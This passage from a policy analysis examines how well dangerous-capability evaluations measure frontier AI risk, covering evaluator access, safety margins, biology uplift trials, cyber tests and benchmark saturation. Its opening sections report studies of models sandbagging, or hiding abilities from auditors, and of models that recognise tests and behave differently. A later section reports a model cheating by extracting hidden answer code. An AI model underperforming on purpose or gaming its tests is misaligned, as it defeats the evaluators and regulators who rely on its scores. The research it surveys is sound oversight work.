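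Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, made the problem harder by having one team try to fool another. The first team prepared five models. Two of them sandbagged, or deliberately underperformed, on certain tests, and the other three were honest but had odd habits meant to arouse suspicion. The second team had 160 person-hours to identify the sandbagging models by reading the models' answers, trying different prompts and examining their internal activity. It classified only one of the five correctly, labelling all three honest models as sandbaggers. With another 80 hours and permission to train the models, it classified two of the five correctly.

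The training results were much better than that score suggests. Training on a single correct example raised the model that underperformed across many tests to slightly above its performance with the password. The other model underperformed on only one test, and the team ran out of time to train it on an example from that test. When the researchers tried this after the game, its score rose by 35 percentage points. Prompting was unreliable. Training the models not to refuse recovered nothing, so an evaluator who has a version of a model without refusals can still miss a hidden ability.

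The team did poorly at telling deceptive models from honest ones, partly because training sometimes improved the honest models too. This matters less to a regulator who wants to know what a model can do than to someone who wants to know whether it is deceptive, because an attacker could use an ability that appears after one example whether or not the model had been hiding it.

These successes warrant some caution. Taylor and colleagues note that an ability locked behind a password may be easier to recover than one that a model withholds for its own reasons. They also had only ten models, five of them from a trial game, and one team of testers. In *Exploration Hacking*, Jang, Falck and colleagues (2026) found that reinforcement learning failed to recover abilities from some models built to resist it, although training on correct examples recovered them quickly.

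Correct examples may not exist for the most dangerous tasks. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) uses a technique that doesn't need them. The tester writes the opening of the model's answer. This alone recovers only part of the hidden ability, and the study uses it as a starting point for a search through the model's internal components.

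### Whether models recognise tests and hold back

Taylor and colleagues cite evidence that frontier models can sometimes recognise tests and behave differently in them. The clearest concern so far is about models' conduct. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) mentions Claude Sonnet 4.5, which rarely deceived anyone in tests by the evaluation group Apollo Research. Apollo worried that the model might have behaved well partly because it recognised the tests.

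To lower its dangerous-capability score, a model that recognises a test would also have to withhold an ability it would otherwise have shown, and do so consistently enough to change the result. Models can do this when people train or instruct them to. Taylor and colleagues trained models to underperform, and OpenAI's testers instructed GPT-6 Astra to do badly on hazardous-knowledge questions. Neither experiment shows that a frontier model has withheld an ability on its own initiative in a real dangerous-capability evaluation. On this evidence, recognising tests has changed how models behave, but nobody has shown that it has reduced measured dangerous capability.

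The lack of a documented case is only mildly reassuring, because testers might not notice one. The second team in the auditing game found nothing suspicious in the answers of the model that underperformed most widely. Taylor and colleagues recommend that developers train a model on examples of the task before relying on its score. This would help whether the model was deliberately underperforming or the testers had just written poor prompts.

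### How much access outside testers get

Outside evaluators can follow that advice only if the developer lets them train the model. Charnock and colleagues propose three levels of access, each including everything in the one before it.

| Level | What evaluators can do with the model | What the developer tells them | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1, "black-box" | Send requests, read its answers and reasoning, use versions without refusals, turn filters on and off | Basic facts about training topics, safeguards and the company's own results | At least 20 business days |
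| AL2, "grey-box" | Train it on their own data, change how it selects words, see the probability it gave each one | How the company ran its own tests, and which tools and settings the product uses | At least 20 business days |
| AL3, "white-box" | Inspect and alter its internal activity, and train it towards any goal they choose | Full internal test reports and details of the training data | More than 20 business days |

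The 20 days come from the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, under which that is long enough for most evaluations. Evaluators often get much less time. For example, AISI and Apollo had under a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

Charnock and colleagues suggest that AL1 may suit minor updates and low-risk models, AL2 may suit models that are much more capable than their predecessors, and AL3 may suit cases where the decision to release depends on the results. Evaluations used as legal conditions for release would fall into the last group. Yet as of January 2026, Charnock and colleagues knew of no case in which outside evaluators had tried white-box access on a closed model.

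Evaluators who can only send requests to a model miss more of its capabilities because they have to think of the right requests. In the hidden-ability experiments, training on correct examples worked most reliably, but it requires AL2. Evaluators with AL1 can use a version of the model that doesn't refuse requests. This would have solved the problem with gpt-oss's long-form biology answers, but removing refusals recovered nothing in the auditing game.

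Evaluators also miss capabilities when they have too little time. Charnock and colleagues say that evaluators with three weeks or less can rarely design new tests, build a scaffold for the model or repeat runs that failed for technical reasons. METR, for example, found that its scoring software had rejected some correct answers because of stray spaces, and rescored them after reading the records. An evaluator with four days might have reported the lower score. Evaluators need both enough time and deep access to the model, because neither makes up for a lack of the other.

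Developers have reasons to limit evaluators' access. Evaluators with deep access could leak trade secrets or ways around the safeguards, staff have to supervise them, and a model can change so much during a 20-day evaluation that the company releases a different version from the one tested. Charnock and colleagues think that secure interfaces and confidentiality agreements make AL2 achievable now. They base their access levels on published practice and expert opinion and do not measure how much capability evaluators miss at each level.

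### Can standards and safety margins bound the gap?

Bowen and colleagues accept that tests may substantially underestimate a model's capabilities. They propose treating each score as a lower bound and having policymakers leave a conservative safety margin above it. METR (2024) had proposed something similar in its example evaluation protocol. The margin would cover improvements made by the developer before the next round of tests, or by malicious or careless outsiders, especially if someone steals the weights.

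Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* describes a more ambitious approach, in which the developer tests a stand-in that is at least as dangerous as the real attacker. If the stand-in can't cause the harm, the attacker shouldn't be able to either. The gpt-oss study comes close to this, since few attackers would have OpenAI's training methods and a budget in the millions. This inference may fail if techniques improve radically after the test, a difficulty Redwood Research recognises. The problem persists for open-weight models, because people can keep applying new techniques to the same model.

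The measurements suggest that no single margin would suit every field. A larger budget raised scores on HealthBench and SWE-Bench Pro by no more than one percentage point on average. On Humanity's Last Exam, the average gain was about 12 points, and some models gained more. In cybersecurity, raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens multiplied the time horizon by seven. A margin wide enough for cybersecurity would hold back many harmless models if a regulator also applied it to medicine.

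Even within cybersecurity, the margin depends on how many tokens the attacker can use. AISI gives the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and might reach 30% with 50 million. If each doubling of tokens adds the same amount, it adds about 5.4 percentage points, and an attacker using 200 million tokens per attempt could expect to succeed about 41% of the time. The gains must level off eventually, but AISI's data do not show at what number of tokens.

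This also undermines a standard of raising the budget until the score stops rising. METR (2026) notes that evaluators commonly report the score at that point, but that the method gives no result if the score never levels off. A regulator would instead have to name a budget, and so decide how well-funded an attacker the test should represent. AISI is working on "minimum informative budgets" and on ways to predict results at large budgets from runs at smaller ones.

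Cost is a weak reason for a low token limit, at least for tasks like AISI's. AISI's runs with a limit of 50 million tokens cost about $10 each on average, and all cost less than $60. At that average, five attempts at each of 71 tasks would cost about $3,550, which is trivial for a frontier developer. Longer simulated attacks and much larger token limits would cost more, but a standard could require the cheap runs for every model and the expensive ones only when performance is still improving with more tokens.

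A standard could also make developers report the test conditions for each score. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of academic AI evaluations, argues that a capability claim without those details is only a claim about one test configuration. McFadyen and colleagues want evaluators to publish scores across a range of budgets and to compare models only under the same conditions. If a model's legal release depended on these scores, developers would also need to report whether the testers removed the model's refusals, what further training they gave it and how long they had.

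Such rules would close much of the gap that comes from low budgets, refusals and rushed work. They would help least with abilities that no expert can demonstrate, such as developing the new biological threats that OpenAI's Critical threshold covers. Testers would struggle to write correct examples for such a task, and a regulator would have no past measurements for setting the margin.

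## Whether test scores track real-world danger

Better elicitation gets testers closer to a model's best possible score. A regulator also needs to know whether a model that does well on the test is dangerous, and whether one that does badly is safe. The International AI Safety Report 2026, written by experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, calls this problem the "evaluation gap", meaning that results from tests before release do not reliably predict how useful or risky a model will be once people use it. Test tasks tend to be tidier and narrower than real ones, and similar questions may have appeared in the model's training data. The gap would remain even if testers had unlimited time and full access.

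### What written biology tests measure

SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test contains questions about how to fix problems in virology experiments. SecureBio tried to write practical questions whose answers nobody could find online. Expert virologists averaged only 22.1% on questions in their own specialties, according to *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, an analysis by Ho and Berg (2025) for the research group Epoch AI.

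That low figure is partly due to the test's format. Test-takers must pick out every correct statement from a list of four to ten, and experts had 15 to 30 minutes per question (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026, *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*). An expert who judged each statement correctly 80% of the time would get all of a six-statement question right only 26% of the time (0.8^6). A model with twice the experts' score is therefore better at these questions, but it doesn't necessarily have twice their knowledge of virology.

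Ho and Berg reviewed the biology tests of eight AI companies in June 2025. They considered the Virology Capabilities Test much more informative than the two other common tests, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy and LAB-Bench. The Proxy resembles a textbook quiz. In one set of LAB-Bench questions, the model has to find errors deliberately inserted into published protocols, but Ho and Berg point out that an attacker could look up the correct protocol. GPT-6 Astra's shortfall on a test of this kind is therefore weak evidence of safety.

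They concluded that a low score on the public tests is a good sign and a high score is "highly ambiguous". This makes sense if the knowledge in the questions is necessary but not sufficient for building a weapon. An attacker would also need manual skill, equipment and materials, which written tests barely measure. Some developers make the same distinction. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) places the Beam model among the best performers on the text-only part of the Virology Capabilities Test, but describes the test as a measure of relevant knowledge, not of the ability to carry out an attack from start to finish.

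Ho and Berg could not judge many of the companies' private tests, because the companies published so little about them. In one of Anthropic's trials, for example, the internet-only group scored 25%, and the threshold for significant extra risk was five times that, or 125%. Anthropic had not published the range of possible scores, so readers couldn't tell whether anyone could reach the threshold. Ho and Berg found no strong evidence that models could enable amateurs to build biological weapons. They still thought Anthropic was largely right to tighten its safeguards for Claude Opus 4, because the tests couldn't rule out that possibility.

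### Novices at a screen and at a laboratory bench

Unlike question sets, human trials test whether people can use the information a model provides. Zhang and colleagues gave novices eight sets of biology tasks to do at a computer, either with several AI models or with only the internet. Ten people without scientific backgrounds answered the shorter questions over two months, alternating between the two conditions. Another 47 people, who had technical backgrounds, typically did one long task each, in a single condition.

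Novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as novices without it (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). On three of the four question sets with expert scores, the novices with AI also outscored experts who had only the internet. However, the models alone often scored higher than the novices using them. A novice could therefore do well by copying the model's answer, and the fourfold gain partly measures how well the models answer the questions. The study is stronger evidence that novices can obtain expert-level answers than that they can act on them.

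*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* reports a trial by Active Site that tested whether novices could act on what models told them, using several of the same models in the same year. The 153 participants had 39 four-hour sessions in a fully equipped laboratory and were taught only safety and how to use AI. The core tasks were growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing a type of virus used in gene therapy. The AI group had access to the internet and to models with their safety filters turned off. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group each one came from.

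| Outcome | Internet only | With AI | P-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completed all three core tasks | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.759 |
| Grew cells successfully, all participants | 55.3% | 68.8% | 0.059 |
| Grew cells successfully, regular attenders only | 62.5% | 79.7% | 0.025 |

A P-value is the probability of a difference at least this large in AI's favour if AI had no effect, and researchers usually call a result significant when its P-value is below 0.05. The one significant result in the table is weak evidence on its own because it leaves out 25 people who dropped out or missed too many sessions, and it is one of several comparisons. There were other signs of a modest benefit. The AI group grew cells about six days sooner, and more of its members reached 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked.

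After seeing the results, the researchers combined the data from all five tasks in one statistical model. They estimated that AI would make a novice 1.42 times as likely to succeed at a typical task of this kind, with a 95% credible interval of 0.74 to 2.62. AI could therefore make no difference or even lower a novice's chance of success, but the estimated probability that it helps was about 85%.

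The contrast with Zhang and colleagues' fourfold gain is good evidence that written tests overstated how much models of that generation helped novices in a laboratory. Consistent with this, participants in both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model, perhaps because a video can show how to handle cells.

### What the null result leaves open

A finding of no significant difference does not prove that AI had no effect. Because so few people completed the core tasks, the 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the AI group's completion rate to the other group's ran from 0.24 to 2.62. The data are therefore compatible with AI cutting the completion rate by about three-quarters or multiplying it by more than two and a half.

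The researchers had planned for much higher completion rates, of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. At the internet group's actual rate of 6.6%, they calculated that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, which would have raised completion to about 12%. By a standard sample-size formula, a trial with an 80% chance of detecting a doubling of the completion rate itself would need about 320 people in each group, more than four times as many as Active Site had. A regulator therefore could not use this trial to rule out a doubling.

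Experts' forecasts were also too high. For *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 47 experts in biosecurity and virology and 30 superforecasters (people with strong forecasting records). Respondents forecast that 12% of the internet group and 27% of the AI group would complete the core tasks. Someone who set a legal threshold from expert opinion in early 2025 would probably have expected far more uplift than the trial found.

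A later study suggests that part of the reason was faulty advice. In November 2026, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans reported in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* what they and colleagues at SecureBio and the research organisation RAND had found in the participants' chat records and notebooks. In one step, participants had to pick the right DNA fragments from a list, which they could do entirely on a computer. The original researchers had counted 56 people in the AI group as requesting the correct fragments, and only 12 of them went on to make the correct DNA, so laboratory skill looked like the main obstacle.

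But many of the 56 requested several fragments and then used the wrong ones. Only 29 people used the right fragments and the right method in their last attempt, so the success rate at the hands-on stage may have been as high as 41%, compared with 21% on the original count. The 29 may have been more capable than the rest, though, in which case better advice would have helped the others less than the 41% figure suggests.

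Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes that held people back. They expect that new trials could find more uplift, though only a new trial can show how much. Until one is run, the 2025 result is a poor basis for clearing a 2026 model. The 2025 result also weakens the idea that inexperience in the laboratory will stop novices from causing harm, whatever the model knows. More than half of Active Site's internet-only group managed to grow cells, a task the researchers had expected to be difficult without a mentor. Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak argue in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* that the simplest route to misuse requires only basic laboratory skills.

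The trial may also have made success easier than it would be for an attacker. The participants had a working laboratory and a stock of materials, and they didn't have to combine the separate tasks into one project. But a determined attacker could take longer than eight weeks, and might be better at questioning a model than people with four hours of training. The net effect of these differences is unknown.

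### Company trials of weapons planning

Companies have mostly tested whether AI helps people write plans, which is faster and safer than having them do laboratory work. The Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025) covered seven companies and, as of July 2025, listed a trial only for Anthropic. In that trial, groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon, using either the internet alone or a version of Claude without safeguards. With groups that small, one unusually able participant could noticeably change a group's average.

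Anthropic set a harder task for Claude Mythos Preview in 2026. Biologists with PhD-level training had 16 hours to write a complete protocol for recovering a virus from synthetic DNA. Graders checked each protocol for 18 critical failures, any one of which would ruin the procedure.

| Group | People | Average critical failures |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 10 | 5.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 10 | 6.6 |
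| Claude Mythos Preview | 12 | 4.3 |

*Section 2*, a set of notes on Anthropic's system card, reports that Mythos Preview scored 57.4% on the Virology Capabilities Test, more than twice the experts' average. People using the model wrote significantly better protocols than six people with only the internet, but none wrote a complete one. From the test score alone, one would have expected the protocols to be much closer to workable.

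The results for the two older models show how noisy such trials are. Users of Opus 4.6 averaged one more critical failure than users of its predecessor, Opus 4.5. The Opus 4.5 group had four days to use their 16 hours, while the others had three, and Anthropic warns that differences in conditions may explain some of the results. A legal threshold of, for example, six failures would have flagged Opus 4.5 and cleared Opus 4.6.

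*A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) describes a much larger trial, in which Amazon recruited 527 people with little or no training in the relevant field to plan chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks. Some planned with a search engine, some with an unreleased AI model, and some wrote a plan without the model and then revised it with the model's help. Four to six experts graded each plan without knowing whether its author had used AI.

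| Type of weapon | Model's instruction rated expert-level | Estimated chance of delivering the weapon | Material uplift? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical | 69% | 11% | No |
| Biological | 19% | 7% | No |
| Radiological | 68% | 23% | Yes |
| Nuclear | 26% | 8% | No |

The chemical and radiological rows are the most useful for judging validity. Experts rated the model's instruction about equally highly in both fields, but it gave people material uplift in only one. A regulator who looked only at the quality of the model's answers would have treated the two fields alike.

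A trial marked "No" may still have found some uplift, because Gupta and colleagues counted uplift as material only if it was statistically significant, covered at least 10% of the grading scale, and appeared both when people wrote plans from scratch and when they revised them. In the chemical trial, people improved the operational side of their plans when they revised them with AI, but this did not meet all of these criteria. Strict criteria like these reduce false positives but increase false negatives. In response to the radiological result, Amazon retrained the model and added filters, and in a repeat trial the model no longer exceeded the thresholds.

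Nobody carried out any of the plans, so the estimated chances of success are expert opinion. An expert may overrate a plan that reads well, or reject one for a mistake that its author would have noticed and fixed in the lab. Anthropic itself says that even a perfect written protocol would still be a long way from a working virus.

"Uplift" also means different things in different studies. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) avoids it as a main term because it implies improvement and doesn't specify the study design or the quantity measured. In the trials above, it refers to correct answers, completed laboratory work or graded plans. A law banning models that give "significant uplift" would need to specify one of these measures, because the same model could pass on one and fail on another.

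### From hacking puzzles to real software

Cybersecurity tests began with puzzles called capture-the-flag challenges. The designer plants a flaw in a small program or website and hides a piece of text behind it, and the player scores by finding the text. A computer can mark the answer, and testers can compare models with human competitors. But the player knows that a flaw exists and has already been exploited, whereas a real attacker may search for days in software that has no usable flaw.

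Simulated networks test some of what the puzzles leave out. The model has to explore, steal passwords and move from machine to machine, and an early mistake can block everything that follows. OpenAI's retrained gpt-oss model solved some puzzles but did not complete any network without hints, so its success on puzzles was a poor guide to whether it could carry out a whole attack. A simulation can still make attacks too easy if nobody is watching the network or responding to alarms.

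The third type of test uses flaws in real software. OpenAI's experience with Astra suggests that these tests predict real-world danger best, although Astra is only one model. Astra got a suspiciously perfect score on known browser flaws, and harder tests later confirmed the ability. When it attacked the hardened browser, Astra did more or less what the threshold describes, so OpenAI had little left to infer.

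One company ran all of these tests within a few weeks, and none of them shows what outsiders would do with the model. In November 2025, Anthropic gave a rare account of a real attack, in which a Chinese state-sponsored group used its Claude Code product against about 30 organisations and broke into a few of them. Claude did most of the hands-on work, people made the main decisions, and the group relied largely on ordinary hacking tools. Claude also reported obtaining passwords that did not work.

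Tests that require a model to act alone, or to find previously unknown flaws, could miss this kind of harm entirely, because the attackers needed a model that could do a lot of routine work quickly under supervision. In cybersecurity, a high score on real software is therefore strong evidence of capability, but a low score does not show what skilled people could do with the model's help. Trials comparing hackers with and without AI would measure this more directly than harder puzzles would.

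Even a valid score on a cybersecurity test measures only skill, and defenders need the same skill to find and fix flaws. Anthropic released one model in two forms for this reason. Fable 5, for general use, has safeguards that block high-risk work in biology and cybersecurity, while a small number of trusted partners can use Mythos 5 with the relevant safeguards lifted. The danger depends on who has access and how quickly software companies repair the flaws, neither of which a capability test measures.

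### How often researchers check that a benchmark is valid

The problems with biology and cyber tests are common across AI research. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 benchmarks, or standard tests, for language models from leading conferences held between 2018 and 2024. For the review, 29 experts recorded what each benchmark was meant to measure, what tasks it used and how its authors interpreted the scores.

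About 78% of the papers defined the ability they were testing, but nearly half of those definitions were contested. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. Only 16% of the papers used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare models, and just over half gave any evidence that their benchmark was valid. Some benchmarks also measured unintended skills. For instance, about a fifth required answers in a special format, so a model could lose marks for poor formatting even if it had the ability being tested.

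These figures cover academic benchmarks of all kinds, so we can't infer from them what share of dangerous-capability evaluations have the same faults. Some of those evaluations are probably better, since specialists write them around a threat model. The reviewers also agreed only moderately when two of them examined the same paper. Even so, a regulator shouldn't assume that anyone has seriously checked whether a published, widely used test is valid.

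Esposito and Zhang (2026), in *The Benchmark Ceiling*, argue that this matters for government because officials, investors and the public all use benchmark scores to compare AI systems. They represent a score with a simple equation:

s = q + ξ + ε/B

Here, s is the score and q is the quality people want to measure. ξ is systematic bias, such as a test that rewards the wrong skill, and ε is random noise. B is what they call benchmark validity, which in their model depends on how well the questions separate the best current models from one another. As B falls, the noise grows and the score becomes a less reliable measure of q. They expect B to fall as models master the easier questions.

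The equation also shows why a test that ranks models well may still be unfit as a legal condition for release. Raising B shrinks the noise but leaves ξ unchanged. The Virology Capabilities Test could rank every model correctly by virology knowledge and still mislead a regulator about how much each one would help a novice in a laboratory. Validity in Esposito and Zhang's sense is therefore only part of construct validity, and a regulator would also need evidence on the bias.

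They think private companies will spend too little on good tests because most of the benefit goes to other people. They propose public or partly public funding, independent management, and a protected supply of fresh questions combined with openness about how the organisers run the test. The equation organises the argument but doesn't measure anything, so a regulator can't use it to determine how much validity a particular test has lost.

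### Bad tests can err in either direction

Because of problems like these, *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) recommends that policymakers work towards precise threat models and rigorous experiments "rather than relying on or mandating assessments that lack theoretical validity". A government that followed this advice would not write most current biology tests into law until researchers had checked them against something closer to the real harm.

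A defender of testing can reply that an invalid test may understate danger as easily as overstate it. Written tests overstated how much mid-2025 models helped novices in the lab, but regulators who dismissed high scores for that reason might miss the generation of models for which they are accurate. Ignoring the tests also leaves officials with less evidence about the next model. SecureBio's *The Role of Evals in the Biorisk Evidence Hierarchy* accepts that uplift studies would be the strongest evidence of risk, but argues that evaluations have an important place below them. *Dangerous capability tests should be harder* argues for more demanding tests.

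The reply is right that poor validity is a reason to build better tests, but it does less to justify relying on the current ones in law. If regulators knew that a test always exaggerated danger by about the same amount, they could raise the threshold to compensate. They can't do this for current models because they don't know how large the error is. In biology, they have one reasonably large laboratory trial. Developers have since replaced the models it tested, and the main faults that Rodriguez and colleagues found in those models' advice may be gone.

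Some test results are better evidence of real-world danger than others. A successful attack on well-defended real software is fairly direct evidence of a dangerous ability. A poor score on basic virology knowledge is fairly reassuring if the testers drew out the model's full ability and an attacker couldn't easily look up what it got wrong. High scores on written biology tests are a good reason to investigate further or add safeguards as a precaution, but a poor basis for finding that a model would enable novices to make a weapon.

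Test developers could easily make some improvements, such as defining the ability more exactly, publishing evidence that the tasks represent it, and using material that looks like real laboratory work. OpenAI made some progress on this in November 2026 with BioBasicsBench, which it describes in *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science*. The benchmark has 100 tasks based on raw experimental data, because tests built from the charts and images in published papers may miss the ambiguity of everyday results. It still measures what an AI agent can interpret, not what a novice can do with the agent's advice.

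Researchers would have to compare scores on tests like this with trials of people doing the work to find out whether the scores track real ability. Ho and Berg suggest running such studies perhaps every six months. A regulator could then see whether laboratory success had risen along with written scores, and adjust the thresholds. But the results of Active Site's trial appeared about six months after the laboratory work ended. A regulator would have to pay for much larger trials and get the results sooner for the adjustments to apply to models still in use.

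## How quickly evaluation results go out of date

Even a valid, well-run evaluation covers only one version of a model at one time. The result can go out of date because the test becomes too easy for models, because people learn to get more out of the same model, or because a stronger model replaces it. Repeating the same test helps if the model has changed, but not if the test has become too easy.

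### When models outgrow a test

A test is saturated when the best models score so close to the maximum that their scores no longer distinguish them. Epoch AI points out that the same problem occurs at the bottom of the scale, where a bad model and a far worse one both score zero. A test can compare models only while their scores are between these extremes, and models now move through that range quickly.

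Esposito and Zhang use a formula for how well a single question separates the best models:

d = φ(θ − c)(1 − z)

Here, θ is the question's difficulty, c is the capability of the best current models, and φ is a function that peaks when θ and c are equal. The term z runs from 0 to 1 and rises as the question leaks into training data or developers optimise for it. As c grows, an old question loses value even if nobody has leaked it. In the simplest model in standard test theory, the information a question gives about an AI's ability is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the probability that the AI answers correctly. One question with a 50% success rate therefore gives about as much information as 25 questions with a 99% success rate.

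Cybench, a public set of hacking puzzles, became saturated within months. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 89% on it, and Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released two and a half months later, scored 100%. According to *Section 3* of the notes on Anthropic's system card, Claude Mythos Preview also got a perfect score, and Anthropic no longer considers Cybench informative enough about frontier models. Anthropic also tested Mythos Preview on CyberGym, whose 1,507 tasks involve reproducing known flaws in real open-source software. OpenAI's testers similarly moved to a harder test after GPT-6 Astra got a perfect score on ExploitBench.

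Biology tests are harder to replace. Longterm Wiki, an unofficial reference site, quotes Epoch AI as finding that publicly described biorisk benchmarks are "essentially entirely saturated". OpenAI still used two possibly saturated question sets for Astra. Laboratory studies would give better evidence but take months.

Replacing a test may also make it harder to track progress across models. In its system card for GPT-5.5 Instant, OpenAI describes replacing saturated tests of whether models produce disallowed content. It built the new tests around cases that its existing models handled badly. This makes a test harder, but a new model can then look better than its predecessors just because it makes different mistakes. If a developer replaced a dangerous-capability test in this way, a regulator could not treat the old and new scores as one series.

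Saturated benchmarks, on which models score close to the maximum, can hide large differences between models. According to Epoch AI, many of the benchmarks first used to compare GPT-5.5 with the April version of Mythos Preview were nearly saturated. Mythos Preview was much better at developing working attacks, but the gap became clear only with newer tests. A law that restricted every model scoring above 80% on Cybench would have treated Opus 4.5 and Mythos Preview alike.

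### When people get more out of the same model

The elicitation gap can keep growing after testing ends, as outsiders improve their methods. David Slater, co-founder of the security company Armadin, said in Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* (2026) that extra training and human expertise had enabled the company's AI agents to surpass every public cyber benchmark within four weeks.

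Armadin sells AI-run attack testing, so it has an interest in the claim. Slater also said that current tests are far from measuring whether a model can do something dangerous in a real environment. Still, four weeks is much shorter than the six months Ho and Berg suggested between laboratory studies, so a regulator who retested every six months could miss several such improvements.

### When a stronger model takes over

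The results that have changed fastest come from a test of general work rather than dangerous capabilities. The Remote Labor Index gives AI agents real paid freelance projects and measures how often their work is at least as good as a human professional's. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika et al., October 2025), which introduced the test, reported a score of 2.5% for the best agent. In November 2026, Anthropic reported in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* that Fable 5.2 had scored 41.3%. The first figure might have seemed reassuring, but it was badly out of date within about a year.

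METR's time horizons cover a longer period than AISI's. METR's main figure uses a 50% success rate, whereas AISI's used 80%. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa et al., 2025) started the series, and METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* continues it. The tasks are mainly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity.

| Published | Model | Time horizon |
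|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | About 50 minutes |
| August 2025 | GPT-5 | About 2 hours 17 minutes |
| December 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | About 5 hours |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | About 12 hours |
| June 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 11.3 hours, 71 hours or over 270 hours |
| November 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | About a work week |

The later figures are much less certain. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for Opus 4.6. Cotra, who works at METR, explains that the task set has few very long tasks and that METR often had to guess how long those would take a person. METR had introduced an expanded set on 29 January 2026, and its February progress report already described that set as nearly saturated (METR, 2026). In May, METR warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with that set.

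METR (2026) gives three figures for GPT-5.6 Sol because the model often cheated, for example by extracting hidden source code that contained the expected answer. Counting cheating as failure, as METR normally does, gave 11.3 hours. Discarding those attempts gave 71 hours, with a 95% interval of 13 to 11,400, and counting them as successes gave more than 270. METR considered none of these figures robust. It still concluded from other benchmark scores from OpenAI and the long-term trend that the model did not reach OpenAI's Critical threshold for self-improvement.

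*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), published in November, is METR's latest update. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the update added much longer tasks and that the time horizon has been doubling about every 3.6 months. METR mostly estimated, rather than measured, how long the new tasks would take people, so the top of the new scale is also uncertain.

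Naam (2026) argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that projections from METR's chart greatly overstate what models can do in practice. Naam finds that the projected task lengths at 80% success are 33 times OpenAI's own figure for real work inside the company and 41 times Google's, and that the gap is widening. If dangerous tasks are as messy as this work, evaluation results may stay useful for longer than METR's chart implies. But the Remote Labor Index also uses real projects, and scores on it rose about sixteenfold in 13 months. Hacking is also closer to METR's tasks than most office work is, because success is often easy to check.

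### How long a safety margin lasts

Suppose the ability of a developer's best model doubles every four months, and a legal threshold lies at four times the level testers measured. The developer would reach the threshold in two doublings, or eight months. But if the test showed only half of the model's true ability, the developer would reach it in four months, and a retest after six months would come two months too late.

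More generally, the time left is:

T = D × log₂(R × f)

D is the doubling time, R is the threshold divided by the measured level, and f is the share of the model's true ability that the testers measured. With a threshold at four times the measured level, the formula gives these results:

| Doubling time | Time left if the test showed full ability | Time left if it showed half |
|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 14 months | 7 months |
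| 4 months | 8 months | 4 months |
| 3.6 months | 7.2 months | 3.6 months |
| 2 months | 4 months | 2 months |

Cotra gives a doubling time of roughly seven months for 2019 through 2025. If the test showed only a quarter of the model's ability, no time would remain in any row.

Testing also takes time. If an evaluation takes a month, close to the 20 business days in the EU's code of practice, a developer with four months left has to start within three. If ability doubles every four months and a month-long test shows only half of a model's ability, testing every six months is safe only when the measured level is below about 15% of the threshold. A legislature could require stronger safeguards or more frequent testing above that point, but this would burden the developers of many models that are still well short of dangerous.

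The pace of improvement is easier to estimate than the level. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the blogger ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed the trend, allowing for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. The doubling time never changed by more than 10%, but a systematic error in the human times could change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. At a doubling time of four months, that factor equals 4.8 months of progress, so the original eight months could be anywhere from about three to thirteen.

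The formula also assumes that every doubling takes equally long. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed results for 26 AI models on 228 tasks and found that tasks get barely harder for AI as their length rises from 2 to 30 minutes. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. A fourfold margin could last much longer or shorter than the formula suggests, depending on where the threshold lies.

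Progress may also speed up during the waiting period. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) reports METR's estimate that capabilities at Anthropic are advancing about twice as fast as they did from March 2024 to October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. If the doubling time halved just after a test, the results would go out of date in half the time.

A rule that requires testing every new model before release needs no forecast of when the next model will cross a threshold, unless the rule also covers models that developers use only internally or lets developers skip tests for models that resemble earlier ones.

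### Why naming a test in law is difficult

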